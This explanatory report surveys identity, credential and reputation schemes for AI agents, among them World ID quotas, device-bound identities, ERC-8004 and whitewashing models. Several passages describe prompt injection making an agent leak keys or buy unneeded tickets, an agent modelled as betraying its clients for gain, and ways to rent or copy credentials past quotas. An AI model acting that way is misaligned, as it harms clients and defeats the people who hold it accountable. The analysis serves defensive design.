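Fortune (2025) reported that about 12 million people had been scanned. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. People in more than 150 countries can now download World's identity app, but they still need an Orb to prove they are unique, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Without one, they can complete a quick phone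 check or use a government document to prove facts such as their age. A service that wants one account per person should not accept either in place of an Orb check.

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents, as Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reported. It works with x402, a protocol through which agents pay for services. Exa's *World AgentKit*, a guide to using the toolkit with Exa's web search, explains how the quota works:

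1. The person registers the address of the agent's wallet, which holds its signing key, and approves the registration in World's app. A public record on World's blockchain then links the address to an anonymous "humanId".
2. The agent asks for a search without paying. Exa replies with a demand for payment and a random challenge.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet key.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the humanId and counts how many free requests that person has used this month.

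Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free requests for page contents a month. All of that person's agents share this allowance, and they pay once it runs out. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, makes a similar check before each session and gives verified agents a better browser.

The quota has to be per person because a World ID does not limit how many agents its holder can register. If Exa allowed 100 searches per agent, someone with 50 agents would get 5,000. An engineer at the World Foundation argued in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that payment alone cannot ensure fair access to scarce goods such as tickets, because agents with money can buy them all. The engineer has a product to promote, but the argument holds whenever a seller deliberately charges less than buyers would pay. A firm that runs shopping agents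 for 10,000 customers could still obtain 10,000 quotas if each customer delegated a credential.

AgentKit's public record may reveal more than the 2024 proposal would allow. If every service sees the same humanId, services that pool their records can tell which agents share an owner. Even without a humanId, they can recognise an agent that uses one wallet everywhere. Avoiding both problems would require a separate pseudonym and wallet for each service.

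### Rented and bought credentials

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person benefits from the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential verify any number of accounts. Paid workers would verify accounts and hand them to bots, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) for a fraction of a cent each. If each credential can open only one account, the farm needs a different person for every account.

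That makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it. In the computing registry, an operator could rent a stranger's credential for $5 a day and still make a good profit. Credentials are easier to hand over when people delegate to agents, because registering a wallet is a normal step. A person could approve a stranger's wallet for a one-off fee, and the stranger's agent could then use that person's quota until the registration lapsed or the person withdrew it.

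A renter can also use the credential at every service that accepts it. Suppose 40 services each give away $2 worth of use a month. One quota is worth little, but all 40 together are worth $80 a month. The credential shows each service a different pseudonym, which protects honest users from tracking but also makes it hard for the services to discover that the same rented credential is in use at all 40.

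Adler and colleagues propose making credentials expire or requiring holders to prove themselves again periodically, so that anyone who lends out a credential has to keep cooperating with the renter. A service can also suspend a pseudonym, which locks out the lender along with the renter. Suspension deters people who want to use the service themselves, but not those who enrolled only because somebody paid them. World long used token payments to attract members, though The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reported in July 2026 that World was winding them down.

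Personhood checks also shut out people who cannot enrol. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to keep a credential that depends on having one. An iris scan needs no documents, but people have to be able to reach a scanner and be willing to use it.

### A company

A registry can instead accept only legally registered organisations. The applicant gives a company number, the registry looks it up in the official register, and someone authorised to act for the company confirms which keys belong to its agents. "Know your agent" checks, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, also establish who operates an agent, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do.

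Separate company numbers don't show that two companies are independent, because one person can own both. If forming and maintaining a company costs $500 a year, a second identity costs $1.37 a day, far less than it earns in the computing registry. The check therefore has to identify the people who ultimately own or control each company, and the registry has to count companies with the same owner as one party. An owner can still pay a nominee to be named in their place, so rented identities are a problem here as well.

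Zagarella (2026), in the Internet-Draft *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes recording the person at the start of an agent's chain of permissions. An Internet-Draft is a working paper submitted to the body that develops many of the internet's standards. Zagarella points out that these chains now begin with a key, an account or a running process, and proposes adding evidence that an identified person was live and present. This would help a buyer find out who authorised an agent, but would not show whether two companies had the same owner.

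Company checks offer the least privacy, because many official registers publish directors' names. They also exclude private individuals and informal groups, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

### A device

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to hardware. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a unique key that software cannot read out. The chip's manufacturer signs a certificate for that key. To enrol, an agent sends the certificate to a registrar, which checks that it comes from a recognised manufacturer. The registrar then hashes the chip's public key to make a fingerprint and checks whether any identity in the registry already has it. If none does, the registrar encrypts a secret so that only that chip can decrypt it. The agent returns the decrypted secret and receives its identity.

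The chip is permanently bound to that identity, even if the operator retires it, so nobody can reuse the chip to escape a bad record. An identity can have several chips, which allows for backups, but an agent that loses its only device also loses the identity.

Whether requiring a separate device for each identity makes large-scale fraud "economically infeasible", as Drake argues, depends on how much the fraud would earn. The proposal also accepts USB security keys. If one costs $50, an operator in the computing registry could buy 99 of them for $4,950, earn about $985 more a day, and recover the money in about five days. A company with 10,000 computers already has 10,000 chips and wouldn't need to buy anything. Adler and colleagues also concluded that hardware keys are not scarce enough to show that two holders are different people.

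Besides physical chips, Drake's draft allows virtual TPMs, which don't stop whoever runs the virtual machines from creating many identities, and identities with no hardware at all. For identities without hardware, it suggests starting with a limit of 20 enrolments an hour from one internet address, which still allows 480 a day. Each identity token must state its type of anchor, so a service can refuse the weaker types.

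The one-identity rule also applies only within a namespace, which is a separate list of identities. One device can enrol in several namespaces, and any organisation with a domain name can run its own. A dishonest organisation could therefore issue itself many identities for one device. Drake relies mainly on registry operators and a governing body to catch this by comparing fingerprints, because the services that accept the identities are not expected to see the fingerprints. The shared namespace cannot open until the governing body exists. Until then, a service should accept only namespaces whose operators it has reason to trust.

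The draft is an individual proposal, and the version of 23 May 2026 was due to expire on 24 November. Drake has an interest in its success. Drake's service, 1id.com, issues these identities and had enrolled just over 20 for testing. The company behind 1id.com also runs the two services that the draft lists as accepting the identities.

Device anchoring makes an agent recognisable wherever it goes. Drake defends this by arguing that the reasons for human pseudonymity, such as dignity and free political speech, do not apply to machines. But an agent that makes someone's medical appointments and orders their books leaves a record of that person's life. The draft lets an agent prove what kind of anchor it has without giving its identifier, but that proof alone would not support a quota because one chip could produce it repeatedly.

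Agents on cloud services that lack suitable chips get a lower standing. The permanent binding could also penalise someone who buys a used computer, if a previous owner enrolled its chip.

### Money and time

A refundable deposit is easy to administer, since the platform only has to hold the applicant's money and return it when the applicant leaves. But it costs the applicant only the interest the money could have earned. At 5% a year, a $500 deposit costs about 7 cents a day. A second identity in the computing registry earns $19.60 a day, and a deposit would have to be about $143,000 to cost that much.

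Deposits work better where the platform can confiscate them for misconduct, or where each participant's share is proportional to its deposit, so that splitting the money gains nothing. Otherwise, they are most likely to deter people who don't have the money. Adler and colleagues similarly object that paid accounts burden poorer users without stopping the most profitable abuse. Asking for a credit card without charging it is weaker still, since fraudsters can use virtual card numbers. A card payment also usually identifies the payer, while a cryptocurrency deposit may not.

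Aged accounts cost an operator even less. Suppose a platform lets accounts vote after 90 days. An operator that registers 1,000 accounts in January has 1,000 votes in April. If it also registers ten more every day, ten more become eligible every day from then on. It can also buy old accounts from someone who stockpiled them. One estimate cited by Adler and colleagues put the existing trade in fraudulent accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

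A waiting period helps against attackers who have not planned ahead. If a platform announces a vote and admits only accounts that existed the day before, nobody can create voters in response to the announcement. The wait also slows a banned operator that has no spare accounts. It requires no names or documents, but it delays every honest newcomer.

### The case for anonymity

Many people have good reason not to give their names, and a platform that doesn't collect names can't be made to hand them over. Adler and colleagues point to critics of oppressive governments and quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Biometric Update quoted an identity specialist as saying that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent online platforms hundreds of subpoenas demanding the names behind accounts that may have criticised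 the government.

A platform that needs to count people may not need to know who they are. With per-service pseudonyms, it can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned without learning anyone's name. This answers much of the objection to personhood checks, and it gives a platform that only needs to enforce a quota little reason to demand identity documents.

Some of the objection remains. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that services can still track people through their browsers, and that people who fear exposure may stay silent even if the credential is safe. A government could also deny credentials to its opponents. Enrolment may require sensitive data, and Fortune reported that World's iris scans have led to privacy concerns and government crackdowns in several countries. A service can suspend a pseudonym but cannot sue it, which matters more when a lot of money is at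 stake.

### Choosing an anchor in two cases

| Anchor | What a second identity costs | Who can cheat | Privacy lost | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Rent for another person's credential, or enrolment with another issuer | Dishonest issuers, and people who lend credentials | Little at each service if pseudonyms differ, but the issuer may see documents or scans | People who cannot or will not enrol |
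| Company | The cost of forming a company, plus a nominee if the registry checks owners | Owners who hide behind nominees | Names of directors and owners | Individuals and informal groups |
| Device | The price of another device | Owners of many devices, and dishonest registrars | The agent is recognisable across services | Agents on machines without a suitable chip |
| Money | Interest lost on the deposit | Anyone with enough capital | Often a payment record | People with little money |
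| Time | Almost nothing beyond the wait | Anyone who registers early or buys old accounts | Little | Newcomers, until the wait is over |

Suppose a public library offers each user's agents 100 free translations a month, worth $2 in all. Requiring users to verify a company would exclude most of them, and requiring a deposit would undermine the purpose of a free service. A minimum account age would not limit how many accounts someone could open. If the library set one quota per device, a family sharing a computer might have only one quota, while the owner of a thousand machines would have a thousand.

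The library should therefore count people, using credentials with a separate pseudonym for each service. If it accepts two issuers, it has to plan for some people claiming 200 translations. An attacker who wanted 100,000 translations would need 1,000 credentials, and could not profitably pay more than $2 a month for each. Some people might lend their credentials for that amount, but requiring them to verify again every month would make lending less worthwhile. For users without a credential, the library could set aside a fixed pool of 5,000 translations a month. False identities might use up that pool, but not the translations reserved for people with credentials.

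In a market for $200,000 software contracts, a buyer wants someone to sue if the work fails, and wants to know that three competing bids come from three independent parties. An anonymous credential leaves the buyer with nobody to sue. A company check solves that problem, but an owner could spend $500 on a second company and have it submit an inflated bid to make the first company's price look reasonable. The market should therefore identify each bidder's ultimate owners, count companies under common control as one bidder, and record which person authorised the agent to bid. It can admit sole traders by verifying them as named individuals.

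Documents alone may not be enough, since a fraudster can present somebody else's. Banks face the same problem. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World now offers them tools that both check for a live person and verify agents.

The market should also take a deposit before it awards a contract, so that a winning bidder would lose money by abandoning its name. A 5% deposit would be $10,000, and holding it for 60 days would cost the bidder about $82 in lost interest. A small firm that cannot spare the cash could provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer instead. Bidders would not have to reveal their names to one another. The market can verify them privately, show each bidder under a pseudonym, and disclose the winner's name to the buyer when they sign the contract.

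## Issuing a credential that stays with one agent

Suppose the software market in the last example has checked a bidder's owners and recorded who authorised its agent to bid. A month later, another bid arrives under that agent's name. The market wants to know whether the bid comes from the agent it checked, and other markets may want to rely on that check instead of repeating it. A credential can serve both purposes, but only if it stays with the agent that received it. This is difficult to ensure because an operator can copy the agent's software and private key or give them to someone else.

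### Identifiers and signed claims

Many proposals build on two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The first defines decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which are names that parties create for themselves, usually from a public key. Looking up a DID returns a document with the party's public keys and the network addresses where others can reach it. Many kinds of DID let the holder replace the key and keep the name, for example after a theft. The second, for verifiable credentials, sets a common format for an issuer's signed claims about the party behind an identifier.

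A party can create any number of decentralized identifiers (DIDs), just as it can make up any number of names, so a verifier needs to know whether the issuer would certify the same applicant twice.

The Internet-Draft *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) describes an "agent passport", a credential that lists the agent's name, software version and public key, the issuer, the dates of issue and expiry, and a trust level from L0 to L4. The sample passport also names the principal. An agent can sign its own passport, but then it stays at L0 because nobody else vouches for it. Otherwise the issuer can be the operator's own organisation, a member of a federation whose members recognise one another's passports, or a public service. An outsider can use a passport from the operator's own organisation to identify the company responsible, but not to work out how many independent parties there are.

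### From enrolment to revocation

Suppose the translation firm from the first section wants a marketplace to certify its contract translator. The table shows one way to do it.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The agent, with its new private key | A random number from the marketplace, to prove control of the key |
| Enrolment | A person authorised to act for the firm | A statement that the key belongs to the firm's agent |
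| Issue | The marketplace | The agent's public key and version, the firm's name and an expiry date |
| Presentation | The agent | Each request, with the time and a number it has not used before |
| Delegation | The client, then the agent | A limited permission for the agent, then a narrower one for a sub-agent |
| Renewal | The firm, then the marketplace | A declaration of what has changed, then a new credential |
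| Revocation | The marketplace, or whoever granted the permission | A notice that the credential or permission is no longer valid |

An agent has to sign with its private key as well as show its credential, because anyone who has seen the credential can send a copy. Sharif wants a signature on every operation instead of one at the start of a session. Each signed request includes the time and a number that hasn't been used before, which stop an eavesdropper from sending an old request again.

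The agent's language model should never have access to that key. A web page can contain text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions (prompt injection), and a model that can read a key might reveal it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) therefore puts keys in a separate wallet program that signs requests according to fixed rules. An attacker may still get the agent to request something harmful, but the wallet will reject any request its rules forbid.

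A credential is hard to renew when the model changes. The marketplace signed a particular version number, so a new version needs a new credential, but the firm may not report the change. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a hash of the model's weights on a blockchain. But outsiders cannot check the hash against the running agent because the weights stay secret, and a firm that rents its model through an API has no weights to hash.

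The proposal therefore relies on monitoring the agent's behaviour. In its worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The monitor notifies the owner if the response time moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so it would do so at 280 milliseconds but not at 230. A substitute model of similar speed would pass, and a slow network could set off a false alarm. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest monitoring more features than speed, such as how often the agent refuses a request.

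Revocation conflicts with offline verification, another common requirement. Sharif wants both, but a service that stays offline won't learn that an issuer has revoked a passport. The sample passport in the draft is valid for 91 days, so if a thief took its key on day 10, such a service would accept the thief for another 81 days. Subramanian and Sengupta favour asking a server whether each permission is still valid, and consider the delay acceptable in most cases. Short expiry times also limit the damage, but they require frequent renewals.

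Even with an online check, an owner can revoke an agent's permission too late to stop a trade. In Ramil and colleagues' example, an owner also becomes suspicious of her trading agent while it has a $50,000 trade pending. Their rule makes any trade above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks of the blockchain, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If she revokes the permission 5 blocks after the agent submits the trade, the revocation becomes final at block 25 and stops the trade, but if she waits until block 50, it becomes final at block 70, after the trade could have gone through.

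### Why each grant may only narrow the last

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, and each handover could give the next agent more power than the principal intended. The usual rule is that a grant may narrow the permissions it came from but never widen them. If an agent may perform a set of actions A, spend up to B dollars and act until time T, then any grant it makes must satisfy

A′ ⊆ A, B′ ≤ B and T′ ≤ T

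Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate the rule with a holiday in Paris. A traveller signs a grant that lets a coordinating agent, Atlas, arrange a trip for two with a budget of $5,000. Atlas signs a narrower grant that lets a second agent, Skyway, reserve flights for up to $1,500. Other agents receive grants for hotels, restaurants and local transport. At first they may only hold reservations. Once the traveller approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes those grants and issues new ones that allow payment.

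When Skyway contacts an airline, the airline can follow the chain back to the traveller. It checks each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked a grant, and compares each grant with the one before. If Atlas had given Skyway $6,000, the airline would refuse the booking. If the traveller revokes Atlas's grant, every grant that depends on it fails too. Comparing amounts and dates is easy, but Subramanian and Sengupta note that what counts as narrower depends on the field. A program can't easily tell whether "a quiet hotel" is narrower than "a hotel near the museum".

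The rule also leaves a gap when several agents share a budget. Atlas could grant $1,500 for flights, $2,500 for hotels, $1,000 for restaurants and $1,000 for transport. Each amount is below $5,000, so each seller would accept its own chain, but together they come to $6,000. The traveller's bank, the wallet program that signs Atlas's grants, or some other party has to keep a running total. This is also necessary if Atlas runs as two instances that each act as if they have the full $5,000.

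### Tokens that a ledger will not move

Narrowing a permission limits what an agent can do with it, but does not stop the operator from selling the identity that holds it. Some proposals try to prevent this with a non-transferable token, a blockchain record that the ledger's rules keep at one address. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed "soulbound" tokens of this kind in 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) explains that a person, company or institution can attest to a soulbound token, and that some designs allow revocation. The tokens are public by default, though zero-knowledge proofs can keep some details private. A token can also record that its holder broke a rule, though the holder can abandon the address where the token is kept.

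*Incentivized Symbiosis* (2024), by Chaffer and co-authors, proposed soulbound tokens as credentials for both people and AI agents. The tokens would certify expertise or consistent contributions and give access to higher-value tasks or governance rights. Chaffer's *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) then developed the idea of AgentBound Tokens, which are non-transferable tokens specifically for agents. But if a token gives access to well-paid work, someone will be willing to pay to use it. The more useful the credential, the more the scheme depends on preventing holders from selling its use outside the ledger.

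Ramil and colleagues tie an agent's identity to its model, behaviour, key and owner. Besides the Sybil swarm, their threat model includes an attacker who sees all network traffic but cannot forge signatures. This attacker may swap an agent's model, make the agent exceed its permissions, flood the system with registrations or, as the agent's owner, deny responsibility for it.

The paper reports no experiments and supports its design with proofs and the trading example. Its "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem shows that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent, but it does not limit how many agents the attacker can register under its own keys. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on blockchain registration fees to limit registrations. As with the computing registry, such fees work only if they exceed what another identity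 earns. The theorem also does not cover an owner who sells the private key, since the buyer then has it.

### ERC-8004 and identities for sale

ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, openly allows such sales. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), tied each agent to a blockchain address and an internet domain, and listed transferable tokens as a possible future direction. That draft already let an agent's address approve a replacement address, so an operator could have handed the identity to a buyer.

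The version now in use has a transferable token for each agent. According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, it has run on Ethereum since January 2026 and is available on more than twenty networks. The standard describes three registries:

- The Identity Registry issues the token and gives the agent a number. The token points to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it.
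- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. The registry keeps the individual ratings and leaves it to others to turn them into an overall score.
- The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work and records a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task or verify a proof of which model ran.

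The third registry is not part of the official deployment. Singh reported in September 2026 that its developers had withdrawn it for rework. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification also warns that registering an agent cannot guarantee that its advertised abilities work and are harmless.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an owner sells the token, the registry clears the wallet address that receives the agent's payments. The new owner has to prove control of another wallet before naming it. This prevents payments from going to the seller by mistake. But the feedback is attached to the agent's number, so the buyer acquires all of it. RNWY, a company that sells non-transferable identities, objects that an owner could build six months of good reviews and then sell them to anyone.

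Other proposals treat transfer as a useful feature. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* proposes attaching an agent's identity to another token, so that one sale transfers both. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (2025) describes tokens that owners can trade or lease, each containing an agent's work history and reputation score.

There is a good argument for allowing sales. Businesses change hands for ordinary reasons, and the blockchain records every transfer of an ERC-8004 token. Singh advises checking for a change of owner before relying on an agent's history, and software can do that automatically. A ban might only move the trade to private sales of keys, which leave no such record. But the registry still shows old and new feedback under one number, so a client who doesn't check may trust a new operator because of feedback the previous one earned.

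### Selling, renting and copying an identity

A ledger enforces non-transferability by blocking any transfer of a token from one address to another. It doesn't track who has the private key for the token's address. An owner can send the key to a buyer, who then controls the address and everything attached to it, without any transfer appearing on the ledger. An operator can also sell the login to the account that runs the agent, or sell the company that owns the agent.

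A buyer takes a risk, since the seller may have kept a copy of the key. Issuers can make handovers harder by requiring keys that stay inside a security chip or similar hardware, as Sharif recommends for high-risk uses. The owner then cannot copy the key, but can still let someone else use it by handing over the whole machine or renting out remote access, because the chip signs for whoever controls the machine.

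*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rent out a key without the owner and renter having to trust each other. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The program generates the key, so nobody ever sees it, and signs a message only if its rules allow that party to sign that message in the system's current state. For example, an agent's owner could let a renter sign bids throughout March and give up their own access to the key until the month ends.

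Austgen and colleagues built a working version and say it can make soulbound tokens, among other things, rentable. A rental leaves no direct evidence on the ledger. The program can protect renters only if it generated the key, because an owner who already knows the key cannot offer them the same assurance. Someone who plans to rent out an identity can therefore enrol with a key the program generated.

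As a countermeasure, Austgen and colleagues suggest "complete knowledge", a proof that one party knows the key and can use it without restrictions. If an issuer demanded this proof at enrolment, a renter would have no guarantee that the owner would stop using the key. But anyone who knows a key can copy it, so complete knowledge is hard to combine with a rule that keys must stay locked in a chip. An issuer may have to choose between making keys harder to copy and making them harder to rent safely.

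An owner can also profit from a trusted identity without giving anyone access to it. The owner's agent accepts a job, sends it to an unknown agent and signs whatever comes back. The credential stays with its original holder, but another agent does the work. Preventing this requires evidence about the work itself.

Holding the named operator liable for everything the key signs discourages all these arrangements. The translation firm will hesitate to let a stranger use its name if it has posted a $10,000 deposit and a client can sue it. An anonymous operator with no deposit has much less to lose.

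Sharif's draft requires simultaneous instances of an agent to have different identities, but an issuer cannot see whether an operator has copied a key from one server's memory to another. Services could require each signed request to include a hash of the previous one. Two copies working independently would soon send different requests that contain the same hash, which would reveal the duplication to anyone who saw both. An operator could avoid detection by making the copies take turns signing.

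Sharing a credential does not by itself give an operator more votes or a larger quota. If a registry gives each identity one vote, a thousand instances with the same credential still have one vote. Sharing matters when the number of instances affects the result, for example when copies overspend a shared budget. Non-transferability does not stop an issuer from giving the copies separate identities, so it cannot replace a scarce anchor, but it can make it harder to buy somebody else's anchored identity.

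### An agent that its operator copies, retrains and sells

Whether an agent should keep its record depends on what the record describes. Suppose the translation firm's contract translator has completed 400 rated jobs. The ratings are evidence about the software's work, while unpaid refunds and broken agreements are evidence about the firm, so one record can be transferred without the other.

In January the firm runs 20 instances of the translator to handle a busy month. They have the same instructions, model and tools, so their work should count towards the same 400-job record. The firm can give each instance its own short-lived credential that names the main agent. If one instance makes an expensive mistake, the firm can find that instance and shut it down without stopping the other 19.

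In March the firm copies the translator and offers the copy under a new name. The 400 ratings are some evidence of the copy's quality, since it is almost the same software. But if both agents display all 400, clients may think two separate agents each did 400 jobs. The copy should start with no ratings of its own and a visible link to the original. It should also carry the firm's record of disputes, or the firm could escape that record by copying its agent.

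In June the firm moves the original translator to a new model. Clients still need a stable name for complaints and payments, so the agent can keep its identifier, but the marketplace should issue a new credential with a new version number and list the 400 ratings under the old version. Singh makes a similar point about ERC-8004, where last month's feedback may describe an agent that has since changed. A small correction to the agent's instructions probably doesn't justify a new version, so the marketplace needs a rule for which changes do.

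In September the firm sells the translator to a competitor. If the software stays the same, its ratings remain useful to clients. But clients can't judge the buyer by the firm's record of paying refunds. The marketplace should revoke the old credential, check the buyer and issue a new credential that records who owned the agent when it earned each rating. This fits Sharif's rule that an identity can move to another instance only with the issuer's consent.

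| Event | ERC-8004 | Non-transferable token | What clients need |
|---|---|---|---|
| More instances | One record can cover them all | One record can cover them all | One record, and a way to trace each instance |
| A copy under a new name | A new token has no feedback | A new token has no history | A link to the original agent and its operator |
| A new model | Old feedback stays with the agent | The token stays at its address | Ratings separated by version |
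| A sale | The feedback goes to the buyer, and the transfer is public | The buyer needs a new token or has to obtain the old key privately | Ratings separated by owner, with unpaid claims left with the seller |

Both kinds of token need further rules to produce the records in the last column. Somebody has to decide whether the new model is different enough to matter and whether the buyer is independent of the seller. On a marketplace, the operator can make these decisions. ERC-8004 leaves them to whoever reads the registry.

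### Standards at the end of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that receives Internet-Drafts, discussed these problems at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. The group responsible for OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to a user's accounts, also held a joint session with a group that works on identities for running software. They discussed whether an OAuth identifier names a program or one instance of it, which earlier work had not always made clear.

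Several people have submitted their own proposals to the IETF. Sharif's describes a general framework but doesn't define the exact messages agents would exchange. It expires on 27 February 2027 unless an update replaces it. Sharif, whose company works on AI security, also surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol for connecting models to tools and data. In April 2026, 99.4% of them had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against repeated messages.

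In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the work of other bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them, and had begun an initiative on agent standards in February. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, had proposed ways for an agent to act on a user's behalf without pretending to be the user. But its method of obtaining consent relied on a person approving requests, and Otsuka and colleagues thought people could not keep up with autonomous agents.

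They considered short-lived certificates for running instances the most mature part of the field, and found that OAuth handled a single delegation well. Adoption lagged behind the technology. According to figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. With a shared key, an organisation cannot revoke one agent's access without interrupting the other agents that use it.

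The standards efforts may fit together better than their number suggests. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between those two bodies than one might expect. For now, a marketplace can use existing formats for identifiers, credentials and single delegations, but it has to write its own rules for copied agents, model updates and sales.

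### Knowing who is asking and what they will do

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity layer for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, which is a technical reason to take the objection seriously. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because a hijacked agent still has its valid credential.

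Sharif proposes checking identity first and then deciding on each request separately. The service verifies the passport, compares its trust level with the risk, applies its own policy, checks limits such as spending, and looks for a revocation. If a malicious web page led Skyway to buy unnecessary tickets, Skyway's identity would not stop the purchase, but its grant would cap the loss at $1,500. The signatures would show which agent made the purchase and who had authorised it, so the traveller would know whom to hold responsible and whose access to revoke.

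Limits on an agent's permissions would contain the damage, but without an identity nobody would answer for it, and the same operator could return and use another grant. The limits are still needed because an identity would show who was responsible only after the money had gone. Even then, as Ramil and colleagues point out, their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than they have already deposited. Recovering anything beyond the deposit depends on the courts.

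Services do not always need the principal's name to make these decisions. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has permission for an action without revealing who gave that permission. The instructions behind a request can be very personal. An airline that sees every detail might learn that a passenger has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. To sell the ticket, it needs proof of payment and the passenger details the law requires.

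## Building a reputation that is hard to fake and costly to abandon

A credential shows a buyer which agent made an offer, but not how well that agent works. Buyers judge that by its record with earlier customers. An operator can escape a bad record by whitewashing, which means dropping the identity and returning under a new one. It can also fake a good record by having its own agents praise one another.

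### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies whitewashing with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

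If players can't change their names, they can sustain full cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last round, and cheating anyone who didn't. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name, be treated as a newcomer and cheat again.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them at first. A player who cheats then gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1), but loses 2 points on meeting an established player under a new name (−1 instead of 1), so anyone likely to stay does better by cooperating. The dues are wasteful, though, because a newcomer and an established player together earn 1 point instead of 2. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, and newcomers cooperate with one another, this loses about 9% of the points that full cooperation would yield.

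In theory, players could welcome newcomers and still deter cheating by threatening that everyone will stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would then end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. When people can easily replace their names, sustaining cooperation therefore requires distrusting newcomers, and honest newcomers bear most of the burden.

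In an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, an impostor deceived members for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting. The others agreed to let a coordinator verify that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

One remedy Friedman and Resnick discuss is an entry fee. It lets members trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat has to pay again for each new name. Unlike the time people spend on a deliberately tedious registration form, the fee isn't wasted, because somebody receives it. But a fee keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining, even though admitting them would put almost no burden on the system.

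The alternative is a free name that its holder can't replace. As with the personhood credentials described earlier, an issuer gives each person one pseudonym per "arena", such as a group of related forums, so members can't shed their records there. This excludes people who can't enrol, and anyone who loses a good reputation through an honest mistake can't start again.

The game allows each player only one name at a time, but an operator of agents can prepare spare names in advance. This is still expensive if each spare has to pay dues to strangers, but if the operator's own agents act as the established players, the operator pays the dues to itself.

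### When betrayal pays

An agent with an excellent record may still decide to sacrifice it for immediate gain. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this decision. It describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1: its level F, which is how good its ratings are, and its maturity M, which is how much evidence supports them. Together these determine v(F, M), the amount of business clients entrust to the agent. Both need to be high, because clients give little work to an agent with a perfect score from two customers or to one with a long record of failure.

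In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and betrayal:

- If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles. Good work costs effort but raises F, and continued business builds M.
- If it betrays its clients, it takes part of what they have entrusted to it, forfeits any deposit and pays the cost of setting up again. It then restarts with a low F and M.

Betrayal pays when

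gain from betrayal > value lost by restarting + reset cost + forfeited deposit

An agent that restarts under a new identity loses the difference between what it would have earned by staying honest and what it earns after restarting. Suppose an agent earns $100 a week and has a weekly discount factor of 0.98, so a dollar next week is worth 98 cents today. Its future income is worth 100 + 98 + 96.04 + …, or 100/(1 − 0.98) = $5,000. If it cheats, restarts, and earns nothing for ten weeks before its business recovers, its future income is worth 5,000 × 0.98¹⁰, or about $4,085, so restarting costs it about $915. If a new identity is free, stealing more than that is profitable unless a deposit covers the difference.

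| Weeks without income | Value of income after restarting | Value lost | Deposit needed to deter a $3,000 theft |
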